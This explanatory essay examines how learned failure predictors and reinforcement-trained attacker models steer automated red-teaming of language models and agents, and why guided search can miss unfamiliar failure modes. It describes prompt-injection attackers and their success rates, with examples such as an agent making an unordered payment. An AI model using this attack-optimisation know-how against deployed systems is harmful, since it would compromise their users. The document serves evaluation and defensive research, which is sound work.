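# Using learned predictors of model failure to steer red-teaming, and the blind spots they create

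## How a learned model can steer the search for failures

Red-teaming means testing an AI system, called the *target*, by looking for inputs that make it fail. A chatbot may fail by producing an insult or instructions for a crime. An agent, which reads e-mail, runs code and acts for its user, may fail by making a payment the user never ordered. Developers red-team a system before release so that they can fix the failures they find, and many also publish the results as evidence of safety.

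People once did nearly all of this work by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, paid most of them between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and collected 38,961 attempts to make its models misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026), which announces an automated attacker of the same name, describes human red-teaming as time-intensive and difficult to scale. Failures have also become harder to find. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest model at the time, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are messages that try to make a model disregard its developer's instructions.

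Random testing is a poor way to find failures this rare. Suppose a target fails on a share ε of the inputs it will receive. The chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−εn). After 1/ε tests that chance is still about 37%, and it takes around 3/ε tests to bring it down to 5%. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles before it could be reasonably confident that the car was worth deploying. In the paper's experiments, a simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall. A 95% chance of seeing a fall required more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than the agent's entire training.

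Most of the cost of red-teaming comes from running the target model and paying people to supervise it. A small neural network can score a possible input for almost nothing. The case for learned guidance is that these scores could screen out inputs the target would probably handle well, so testers can spend their budget on the rest.

### The loop

Automated red-teaming of language models took its first form in 2022. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model answer them, and a classifier pick out the offensive answers. Once the results feed back into the choice of questions, the procedure becomes a loop:

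1. An *attacker model* writes a test input, or a program draws one from a pool.
2. The target runs on that input and produces a reply or an action.
3. A *judge*, which may be a classifier, another language model, a fixed rule or a person, decides whether the target failed.
4. A learning procedure uses the verdict to change the *proposal distribution*, the probabilities with which the search picks its next input.
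5. The search draws again, from the changed distribution.

Perez and colleagues first sampled half a million questions from the attacker model, using a one-line prompt and no feedback. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. They then tried increasingly strong forms of learning. The mildest put earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, chosen with probability proportional to e^(10r), where r is the classifier's score for the reply. A question with a score of 1 was about 22,000 times more likely to be chosen than one with a score of 0. Another method fine-tuned the attacker on questions that had drawn offensive replies. Reinforcement learning, the most aggressive method, raised the share of offensive replies above 40% but made the questions less varied.

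In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a numerical score called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns from these scores without being shown correct answers. In red-teaming, the attempts are test inputs, and the reward usually records whether the judge found a failure.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind OpenAI's announcement, reports running this loop on a far larger scale, with about as much computing power as the company uses for some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. Each pass begins with a task, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a malicious goal such as leaking private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target through a tool that returns the target's transcript and feedback from judge models, revises it, and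 submits a final version. Automatic checks give a reward of zero to any attack that breaks the rules of the exercise. The remaining attacks are inserted into the target's task, and the outcome is used to train both the attacker and the target (a target that trains during the search is called a *defender*). GPT-Red therefore adapts within one attempt, using the transcripts, and more slowly over thousands of attempts, as its parameters change.

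### Where the learning sits

Past failures can influence the search through three different models, which are easy to confuse because a single system may contain all of them.

A *failure predictor* estimates how likely the target is to fail on an input before the target is run on it. Uesato and colleagues drew a batch of starting conditions at random, scored them all with a predictor, ran the target only on the condition with the highest score, and repeated the process until something failed. A predictor can also rank whole styles of attack. In Ziakas, Loo and colleagues' *Red-Bandit* (2025), the attacker consists of several specialists, each trained in one style, such as manipulation or slang. A bandit policy, a rule that favours options that have worked while still trying the others, chooses the next specialist based on the target's earlier responses.

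The judge scores each response after the test, and in a learning loop its verdict is also the attacker's reward. Judges are often learned models themselves. Perez and colleagues trained theirs on conversations in which paid testers had provoked earlier chatbots, so it learned what counts as an offensive reply from failures that people had already thought to look for. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true criterion of failure, which an expert applying the developer's policy might settle in each case, from the judge, which is an often highly imperfect stand-in for it. This distinction matters because the attacker learns from the judge's verdicts even when they differ from the criterion testers care about.

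Uesato and colleagues point out that a failure predictor is mathematically the same as the value function of an adversary that earns one point per failure, meaning the score the adversary can expect from each input. Training an attacker model on its successes moves it towards inputs where this expected score is high, so the attacks it tends to write amount to an implicit prediction of what will work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) gives some evidence for this prediction. It compared each new attack with the most similar attack from the previous round of training. If the earlier attack had succeeded, the new one succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than it otherwise did. New attacks also lay close to earlier successes 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as expected by chance. Tava ran each of the three training set-ups only once, so these figures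 are best read as an illustration.

Anyone can check a failure predictor's score for an input that the search would never have chosen, whereas an attacker model's forecast can be inferred only from the inputs it writes. Its low estimates show up only as inputs missing from its output.

### Three ways to miss a failure

A *failure mode* is a group of failures with a common cause or form, such as complying with harmful requests framed as fiction. A search can miss an entire failure mode at any of three points.

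The search may never generate an input that exposes a given failure. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that a biased attacker model puts more probability on some topics and groups of people than on others, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions in the hope of reaching the neglected ones. Generating more questions doesn't help when the design excludes some kinds altogether. Red-Bandit, for instance, can choose only among the styles for which it has a specialist. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red outperformed human testers, but they similarly caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not explore.

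The input may also exist but rank too low to be tested on the target. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if a predictor underestimates the risk of certain conditions, a limited number of guided tests will often understate the true failure rate. Their predictor learned from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, and they note that this is not enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. A ranking based on human judgement can have the same effect. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) try a catalogue of prompt-injection techniques, starting with those they judge most likely to succeed, and stop at the first success in each scenario. Techniques late in the order therefore get fewer trials, and *AutoPI* warns that a technique without a success may have come too late in the order.

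Finally, the target may fail in a test while the judge records a pass. Perez and colleagues regarded such false negatives as worse than false alarms, which a person can check and discard. In one respect this is the easiest of the three losses to recover, because the transcript survives and a better judge can read it later, whereas an input that never ran has no transcript. During training, however, the error also affects which attacks are written next. In Tava's set-up the attacker writes sixteen attacks for each harmful request, and training makes the recorded successes more likely and the recorded failures less likely. If the judge misses an attack that worked but credits others in the group, the attacker becomes less likely to write the missed attack again, until the search no longer generates it.

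Here, a *blind spot* is a failure mode that a search method is very unlikely to test, or that its judge does not record as a failure.

### Attack success rate and coverage

Researchers usually measure an automated attacker by its *attack success rate*. Some define this as the share of individual tests on which the judge records a failure, others as the share of test goals for which at least one of many attempts succeeds. Both definitions give full credit for repeating the same attack. An attacker that uses one working trick on a hundred tests scores 100%, whether the target has one weakness or fifty.

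*Coverage* is the share of the target's failure modes, or of its total failure probability, that a search has reached. These two measures can differ because one common failure mode may account for most of the failures users encounter, while a dozen rare ones account for almost none.

A red-teaming system can have a high success rate and still find few distinct vulnerabilities. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, built a system with two components that tests agents for prompt injection. One component explores for new weaknesses, and the other exploits promising leads. They counted each distinct combination of harmful consequence, injection method and injection place as one vulnerability. The exploiting component alone succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 vulnerabilities, while the exploring component alone succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. Together they succeeded in 52.4%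 and found 96, so a high success rate and broad coverage do not have to conflict.

Damianakis and Psounis found a wider gap between their method and two that learn before the attack. Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, and PIMiner builds a library of strategies. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, doing simulated office, travel and banking tasks.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes reached (of 6) | Techniques reached (of 34) | Sub-techniques reached (of 132) |
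|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 6 | 21 | 38 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, sweeping the catalogue | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, refining one known attack | 68.2% | 5 | 20 | 35 |

The attacker with the highest success rate reached ten fewer techniques than the one with the lowest, even though the coverage figures come from longer runs that gave the trained attackers extra attempts. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes contained a claim of authority. The comparison in the table also depends heavily on whether techniques or broad classes are counted, since Climbing the Hill and the AutoPI sweep cover exactly the same broad classes.

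The catalogue somewhat favours AutoPI, which writes its attacks from the same list used to measure them. With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI still covered the most techniques, at 22.9, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. On a measure of textual variety that ignores the catalogue, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI across the full set of scenarios. A deeper problem is that any such list contains only techniques that somebody has already described, so an attacker could use all of them and still miss a failure mode that nobody has named.

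### The question

Testing whether learned guidance creates blind spots requires comparing a guided search with a random search, or with a group of human testers, on the same budget. The comparison should use a failure mode that is absent from the failures the guide could learn from. Guidance has created a blind spot if the guided search is less likely than the alternative to record at least one failure of that mode. A high success rate or a long list of techniques cannot settle the question.

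A learned guide could either help or hinder the search for unfamiliar failures. Concentrating tests near old successes leaves fewer for other areas, and training does not reinforce an attacker's search for a failure mode that has never yielded a recorded success. In Tava's set-up, if all sixteen attacks fail, they contribute nothing to the update. But Uesato and colleagues make a serious argument that guidance can help. Where random testing has little chance of revealing any failure within a practical budget, it also has little chance of revealing an unfamiliar one, so even a lopsided guide may do better.

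Human testers are a biased standard too. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study produced about 80% of the attacks, so their habits shaped most of that search.

It is also hard to give two methods equal amounts of computation. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that one AutoPI attempt takes 0.6 seconds of processor time and one PIMiner attempt about 14.5, with training included. PIMiner breaks 31.9% of scenarios on its first attempt, compared with 10.4% for the stock attack that AutoPI starts with. But the same amount of computation allows PIMiner 32 attempts per scenario and AutoPI several hundred, and AutoPI then breaks 68.2% by refining that stock attack, compared with 57.3% for PIMiner.

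## What probability theory says a guided search will miss

A guided search misses some failures because of how it divides its tests, whatever the target. Statisticians developed the relevant mathematics to estimate rare events, starting with nuclear shielding design around 1950, and it applies directly to a failure predictor. Similar algebra describes the attacker model that reinforcement learning would produce if training worked perfectly.

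Let p(x) be the probability that the target receives input x in use, and f\*(x) the true probability that it fails on x. f\*(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because the target's behaviour is partly random, so the same input may succeed on one run and fail on another. A failure predictor returns f(x), an estimate of f\*(x).

### One failure, or the failure rate

The best way to use a predictor depends on what the testers want. Uesato and colleagues point out that if testers have a perfect predictor and want a single failure as quickly as possible, they should find the input with the highest f\*(x) and test it repeatedly until the target fails. If the target fails on that input half the time, this takes two tests on average, and no other strategy is faster. But the testers learn nothing about any other input.

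Estimating the overall failure rate requires a wider search, since every kind of failure contributes to the total. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best proposal distribution for this estimate, q(x), is proportional to p(x)·√f\*(x). The square root spreads the tests out. An input that fails 1% of the time gets a tenth as many tests as an equally common input that always fails. Sampling in proportion to p(x)·f\*(x) would give it only a hundredth as many. The two rules are identical if every input either always fails or never does.

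### Importance weights

A guided search tests dangerous inputs more often than users send them, so the raw share of failed tests exaggerates the failure rate. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each result by w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that a user sends input x and q(x) is the probability that the search tests it. If the search picks an input twenty times as often as users send it, a failure on that input counts as one twentieth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the total number of tests.

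The correction works because the search tests x with probability q(x), and multiplying by p(x)/q(x) cancels q(x) and leaves p(x). This fails if q(x) is zero, because the search never tests x. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate, as long as q(x) is zero only where failures have zero probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which applies the method to harmful replies from language models, similarly requires the sampling model and the target to be capable of the same outputs. If a predictor gives some failure mode a score of exactly zero, and the search samples in proportion to score, the estimate will leave out that failure mode no matter how many tests are run.

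When the condition holds, a bad predictor leaves the average correct but makes individual estimates more scattered. The scatter depends on the sum of p(x)²f\*(x)/q(x) over all inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least the square of the sum of p(x)√f\*(x), and equals it only when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f\*(x), which proves the square-root rule.

Real predictors make mistakes, so Uesato and colleagues let the tester replace the square root with another power, f(x)^α. Setting α to 0 gives random testing, and raising it makes the search rely more on the predictor's scores. They suggest a smaller α when the predictor underestimates failures.

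### A familiar and an unfamiliar failure mode

A small example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose 1% of inputs belong to a familiar failure mode, F, and 0.1% to an unfamiliar one, U. The target fails on half the inputs in each and on no others, so its true failure rate is 0.0055. The predictor, which has learned from past failures in F, correctly scores inputs in F at 0.5 but scores all others, including those in U, at 0.0001.

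The table compares three ways of allocating 1,000 tests. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated failure rate, which measures how far estimates typically fall from the true rate.

| Inputs sampled in proportion to | Tests that fail | Chance of finding any failure in U | Weight of a failure in U | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (random testing) | 0.55% | 39% | 1 | 0.0023 |
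| p·√f | 21% | 26% | 1.7 | 0.0010 |
| p·f | 49% | 1% | 51 | 0.0051 |

The search with the highest success rate is the least likely to find U. When it samples by p·f, 98% of its tests land in F, and on average it tests an input from U once in about 50 runs of 1,000 tests. The square-root rule has less than half as many successes but is much more likely to find U, though still less likely than random testing. With a perfect predictor, one test in eleven would go to U, and the search would find about 45 failures there.

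In about 99 runs out of 100, the search using p·f finds no failure in U, and its estimate is close to 0.005, the contribution of F alone. In the remaining run, a single failure in U carries a weight of 51 and adds 0.051 to the estimate, making it about ten times too high. The estimates average to the true rate over thousands of runs, but a developer who tests a model once before release will almost certainly get about 0.005.

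A search that tests only the top-scoring input in each batch, as Uesato and colleagues' failure search does, is even narrower. They used batches of 1,000 or 10,000. In this example, only about one in 23,000 batches of 1,000 contains no input from F. In every other batch, an input from F scores highest, so the search would almost never test U.

### Underestimates that look precise

Testers usually judge an estimate by how much their own results vary. In a typical run of the p·f search, this variation gives a standard error of about 0.00016 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.0047 to 0.0053. That interval excludes the true rate, and the testers cannot detect the mistake from their data.

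Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, use a simple example to prove that a guided search can badly underestimate the failure probability while its estimated error stays small. A system fails when a normally distributed quantity, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, rises above γ or falls below −kγ. The tester knows only about the upper region and samples around γ. With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the true failure probability is about 0.0014, nearly all of it from the lower region, but each test has only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of landing there. The estimate will be about 0.00003, some 44 times too low, with a small estimated error. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives a milder case in which 1,000 samples almost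 always miss a failure region nearly as probable as the one they cover, and the estimate is about 46% too low.

A learning procedure can also end up sampling in a bad place that nobody chose. Owen (2018), in lecture notes on importance sampling (*Monte Carlo*), applies the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves its sampling distribution towards the most extreme results so far, to a system with two random inputs that fails if either one exceeds 6. The two failure regions are equally likely, and the search starts exactly between them. Over ten rounds of 1,000 samples, it drifts towards one region and ends up estimating about half the true failure probability. The same procedure works when failure requires both inputs to exceed 6, because there is then only one failure region.

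Uesato and colleagues argue that accurate estimates are evidence of good coverage, because a badly undersampled failure mode would make the estimates erratic. But they could check accuracy against millions of random episodes, which a tester with an ordinary budget can't do. They also counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a factor of three of the truth. In the example above, 0.005 easily meets that standard without any failures from U.

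The same difficulty arises with language models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model will produce some rare output by chance from a fixed prompt. They use a scoring signal to guide changes to the model's parameters until that output becomes common, then correct the estimate with importance weights. If the signal gives high scores to harmless outputs, the search wastes samples. If it gives low scores to some of the failures, those failures rarely appear and have enormous importance weights when they do. Yang and colleagues consider this second error more harmful, and they warn that the importance weights a tester observes "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". Guidance can work well when the signal suits the event. For one family of outputs with probabilities between one in ten million and one in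 a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including training.

### Giving some tests to random sampling

The simplest protection is to choose some of the tests at random. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed sampling from λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x), where p is the random-testing distribution, q is the guided one, and λ is the share of tests drawn from p. Even if the predictor gives an input a very low score, the search picks it at least λ times as often as random testing would, so no importance weight can exceed 1/λ. Hesterberg generally used a λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

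In the example, giving a tenth of the tests to random sampling improves the estimate much more than it improves discovery. It caps the weights at 10, so a failure in U has a weight of 8.5 instead of 51, and the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.0051 to 0.0021, slightly lower than with random testing. The p·f search's chance of finding a failure in U rises only from 1% to about 6%, because just a hundred of the tests are random. The search would need around 8,500 tests in total to match the 39% chance that random testing has with 1,000.

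When the guide is good, a larger random share makes the estimate less accurate. In *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction*, Yu, Lu and Li (2018) tested random shares of one tenth and one half, the ends of Hesterberg's range, on a problem where the guided distribution was accurate almost everywhere. With 10,000 samples, the mean squared error was about eleven times larger at one half. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives a bound for learned proposals with a similar trade-off. One part of the bound grows with the error in the learned proposal and shrinks as the safe share rises, while another part grows with the safe share. A tester who distrusts the predictor should therefore sample more at random, but has to decide how much to distrust it without having seen the failures it misses.

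Yu and colleagues prefer to ignore any result whose weight exceeds a threshold, which gave them far smaller errors than random mixing. But this assumes that the ignored region contributes little to the total, and that assumption is wrong for red-teaming. In the example, the method could discard the one failure from U that the search happened to find.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided testing side by side. The tester uses the random estimate if random testing finds at least several failures, and the guided estimate otherwise. At worst, this takes twice as many tests as random testing alone. In the example, 1,000 random tests find five or six failures on average, so the tester would normally use the random estimate and avoid the misleadingly precise 0.005 from the p·f search. But even with both searches running, the chance of finding a failure in U is only about 40%,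 almost all of it from the random tests.

Arief and colleagues get a stronger guarantee, but they need a stronger assumption, that any input more extreme than a known failure in every respect is also a failure. This lets them train a classifier that marks out a region certain to contain every failure. They then estimate the probability of that region, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The assumption may be reasonable for some physical systems, but chatbot prompts have no obvious ordering from mild to extreme that would satisfy it.

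Random sampling also needs a distribution to sample from. Developers may have records of what ordinary users send, but an attacker can choose inputs that ordinary users almost never write. If a failure mode accounts for only one in a billion inputs under p(x), random tests are unlikely to find it either.

### Attacker models and the KL penalty

An attacker model's training objective determines a proposal distribution, much as the scores do when inputs are sampled from a scored list. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives a common version of this objective. Let π(x) be the probability that the attacker writes input x, and r(x) the reward, here the judge's average probability that the target's reply is harmful. Training maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference model, p_ref, which is the attacker before training.

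The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(x)/p_ref(x)) over the inputs that the trained attacker writes. It is zero if training has changed nothing and rises as the attacker concentrates on text that the reference model would rarely produce. Yun and colleagues include it to keep the attacks natural and comprehensible, because without it the attacker might earn its reward with strings that no person would type.

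*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that maximising reward without the KL penalty leads to distribution collapse. If one attack works better than all others, the ideal attacker writes only that one, which is the same as testing the maximum of f\* again and again.

With the penalty, the optimum takes a few lines to derive, as in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier, unrelated to the random share above) to enforce this. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to π(x) to zero gives

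r(x) − β[log(π(x)/p_ref(x)) + 1] + λ = 0,

and solving for π(x) gives

π(x) ∝ p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β).

The exponential turns modest differences in success into large differences in frequency. If β = 0.1 and the reference model writes two attacks equally often, one with a success rate of 0.9 and the other 0.6, the first ends up exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, times as frequent, although the second also works more often than not. Perez and colleagues used the same weighting in an early method that chose example questions in proportion to e^(10r). In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, a reward difference of only 0.1 produces a ratio above 10⁴³. They stress that this narrowing is the correct solution to the problem as posed, so more computing power or better optimisation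 will not remove it.

The penalty also makes it harder for unusual attacks to become common. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when two attacks succeed equally often, their relative frequency stays the same as in the reference model, at any β. If the reference model writes one attack a thousand times less often than another, then at β = 0.1 the rarer attack's success rate must be 69 percentage points higher for the two to become equally common.

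*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach a more optimistic conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. An exponential is never zero, so the optimal attacker keeps some chance of writing everything the reference model could write. The conclusion holds if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but a red team with a limited number of tests will almost certainly never see an attack that has one chance in 10⁴³ of being written.

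A larger β makes the attacker less selective but can also make it less effective. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model learning to solve problems, and compared them with a method that rehearses the varied solutions found so far. On a planning task, β = 0.3 kept far more variety than rehearsal and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts (82.5% against 79.7%). On a mathematical task, it again kept more variety but solved only 20.7%, against 81.6% for rehearsal. Neither task involved red-teaming, and the results give no reason to expect a single β to suit every target.

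### How low a score must be

A guided search can therefore find fewer unfamiliar failures than random testing, but only if the predictor scores them low enough. The threshold depends on how heavily the search relies on the scores. When the search samples inputs by p·f, a failure mode gets fewer tests than under random testing exactly when its score is below the average score of all inputs, which is about 0.005 in the F and U example. Under the square-root rule, the threshold is only 0.0003. If the predictor scored U at 0.001, still 500 times too low, the square-root search would have a 61% chance of finding a failure there, compared with 39% for random testing and 9% for the p·f search.

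An attacker model can end up writing few attacks from a mode even when training has measured that mode's success rate correctly. Suppose the reference model writes attacks from F 1% of the time and from U 0.1% of the time. Attacks from F succeed 50% of the time, and attacks from U succeed 40% of the time. At β = 0.1, the ideal attacker writes attacks from U about 22 times as often as the reference model did. At β = 0.01, it writes them about 1/220 as often. In real training, attacks from U may become rarer than they would be for the ideal attacker. If the attacker never happens to try one, their probability may shrink as training makes other attacks more likely.

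Probability theory does not determine what score a predictor will give to a kind of failure it has never seen, so that has to be found by experiment. The 0.0001 in the example was an assumption, and a predictor can be built to behave differently. The one Uesato and colleagues used for their simulated humanoid compares each new input with its nearest neighbours among past tests. Its score is (b + S₁)/(2b + S), where S is the total similarity of the neighbours to the input, S₁ is the part of that total belonging to past failures, and b is a learned constant. For an input unlike anything in the training data, both sums approach zero and the score approaches one half. Such a predictor would rate U as dangerous as F if U looked unlike all earlier inputs, but it would also give a high score to every harmless input that was merely strange, and the search would use up tests on them. If U instead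 resembled inputs that the target had handled safely, the predictor would give it a low score.

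## Evidence from active learning

A failure predictor is most likely to overlook a failure that resembles inputs the target has handled safely. Researchers in *active learning* have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. In active learning, a model chooses which examples people should label for it. It usually starts with a few labelled examples, scores a large pool of unlabelled ones, requests labels for those that look most useful, retrains on the results and repeats. This is close to the loop that guides red-teaming, with a label in place of a test result. (Yun and colleagues' Active Attacks borrows the name, but works by retraining the target.)

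### Three ways to choose the next example

The most common rule, *uncertainty sampling*, selects the example on which the model's prediction has the highest entropy, −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x), summed over the labels y. With two labels, entropy peaks when the model gives each a probability of one half. A red team looking for failures would more naturally select the input with the *highest predicted failure*, as Uesato and colleagues did. *Expected information gain* measures how much the model should learn from a label. Given several models that all fit the past data, it equals the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. This is large when each model's prediction is confident but the models disagree.

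Suppose two models fit the past results equally well, and each estimates the chance that the target will fail on four new inputs.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of the average (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Rules that would select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | Uncertainty |
| Disputed | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | Uncertainty, information gain |
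| Familiar failure | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 | Predicted failure |
| Unfamiliar failure | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 | None |

Selecting by predicted failure misses inputs that the models have not learned to score as dangerous. Uncertainty sampling skips inputs with confident predictions, right or wrong, and can waste labels on inputs where the target's behaviour is random. Information gain avoids that waste but skips inputs on which the models agree. No rule selects the last input, because both models are confidently wrong about it and score it like a harmless input. A more varied set of models would help only if at least one of them scored it higher.

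### A group that the learner never queries

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) show in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* how this can permanently mislead a learner. Their data lie in four groups along a line. From left to right, the first group holds 45% of the points, all negative; the second holds 5%, all positive; the third holds 5%, half negative and half positive; and the fourth holds 45%, all positive. The learner has to choose one cut-off and label everything to its left negative and everything to its right positive.

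A small random sample will probably come entirely from the two large groups, so the first cut-off falls between them, inside the third group. The learner queries the point nearest the cut-off, which is also in the third group, adjusts the cut-off and repeats. The cut-off settles in the middle of the third group, where it classifies that group perfectly but gets the whole second group wrong, for an error rate of 5%. A cut-off between the first and second groups would misclassify only half of the third group, for an error rate of 2.5%. The learner never finds this better cut-off, even with unlimited labels, because it only queries points in the third group. Random sampling would query the second group about once in every 20 labels.

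Dasgupta and Hsu call this *sampling bias*. Their remedy is to sort the data into a hierarchy of clusters, sample at random within each cluster, and move on once nearly all the labels in a cluster are the same. One version chooses clusters by an upper bound on their error rate, so it keeps querying a cluster with few labels until it has good evidence about that cluster.

Even this version can do worse than random sampling. Suppose two clusters are the same size, one split evenly between the labels and the other with a 5% minority. The learner samples the evenly split cluster ten times as often. Random sampling does better if subdividing that cluster never separates its labels, while subdividing the other would cleanly separate the minority. The red-teaming equivalent would be a familiar attack that works half the time and keeps drawing tests away from a small, undiscovered weakness.

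### Missed clusters in real text

In text classification, too, a learner may refine its boundary around one group of relevant documents and never query other, separate groups. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) call this the *missed cluster effect* in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*. They report that about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters news collection were still in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), who introduced the problem, give evidence that no general and efficient method can reduce the bias and correctly identify which classes the learner has mastered, though they also describe situations in which active learning succeeds.

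The effect can be hard to notice because a classifier that misses clusters may still be right about nearly everything it flags. Velipasaoglu and colleagues ran 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling on each of 43 news categories. In one category, 83% of the documents the classifier flagged were relevant, but it found only 54% of the relevant documents. A classifier trained on all the labelled examples found 77%. In a much rarer category, every flagged document was relevant, but the classifier found only 6% of the relevant documents, although a shortage of examples could also explain that result.

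Velipasaoglu and colleagues then restricted the learner to documents containing at least one of ten words that were unusually common in its labelled set. This raised the share of relevant documents found by a relative 5.1% on average, and by 28% in the category where the share had been 54%. The restriction made no difference in the rarest categories, probably because their labelled sets contained too few relevant documents to yield useful words.

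*On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) describes how a learner can overlook an entire class. In the text used for the experiment, people's names were about nine times rarer than cancer terms, and the two never appeared in the same sentence. The initial training sentences contained neither. A learner that selected single words overlooked people's names until it had selected more than 4,000 words, while one that selected whole sentences overlooked them for almost 30,000. During this time, the learner confidently misclassified people's names. It first selected some by accident, because it was unsure whether they were cancer terms, and then learned the class quickly.

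On ordinary news text, though, the learner picked up the less common class much faster when sentences were selected by uncertainty rather than at random, whatever examples it started with. The two classes, people and organisations, were almost equally common and often appeared in the same sentence, so selecting a sentence for one often added an example of the other. A long red-teaming transcript selected for one kind of failure might likewise reveal another, if the judge looks for more than one kind.

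### Searching for confident errors

These learners overlooked parts of their own training data. Searching for a finished classifier's confident errors is closer to red-teaming, because the classifier is the target. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, call such errors *unknown unknowns*. They worked with two classifiers meant to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier misses 5% of those pages, someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one miss, and would also find roughly 1,000 harmless pages that were wrongly flagged. Uncertainty sampling does not help, because it avoids the pages on which the classifier is confident.

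Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find pages that fooled the classifiers. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error, with larger bonuses for errors the classifier had made more confidently. Several earlier designs had failed. Under a flat bonus, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easy to find, so the team created a separate task for offensive pages that the classifier had missed.

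For comparison, student interns checked a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores. They found errors in 9% of the pages in the hate-speech test and 16% in the adult-content test, against 27% and just over 25% of the pages that paid workers submitted. The rates for paid workers are inflated because the workers could see the classifier's verdict before submitting a page, so their abandoned attempts were not counted. A quarter of the errors the workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had passed with 100% confidence, while most of the errors the interns found were near misses. Models trained on the errors from one method did poorly on errors from the other, which suggests that the two methods had explored different regions of the input space.

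The workers' errors also formed patterns that a model could learn, and an automated search depends on such patterns. In Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues' *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), an algorithm chooses the inputs and people only label them. The algorithm first groups inputs with similar features and confidence scores. A bandit then tests one input from each group. Its reward is one point for each confident error, minus a small deduction for labelling. After that, it keeps choosing the group with the highest score, which is the group's average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for groups with few tests.

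Lakkaraju and colleagues used four datasets: 10,000 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, 10,000 sentences labelled as subjective or objective, 50,000 Amazon reviews, and 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They planted most of the blind spots. For example, they trained the photograph classifier only on black dogs and non-black cats, so it tended to mistake white or brown dogs for cats. The search could obtain labels for 20% of the inputs that the classifier had assigned to a chosen class with more than 65% confidence.

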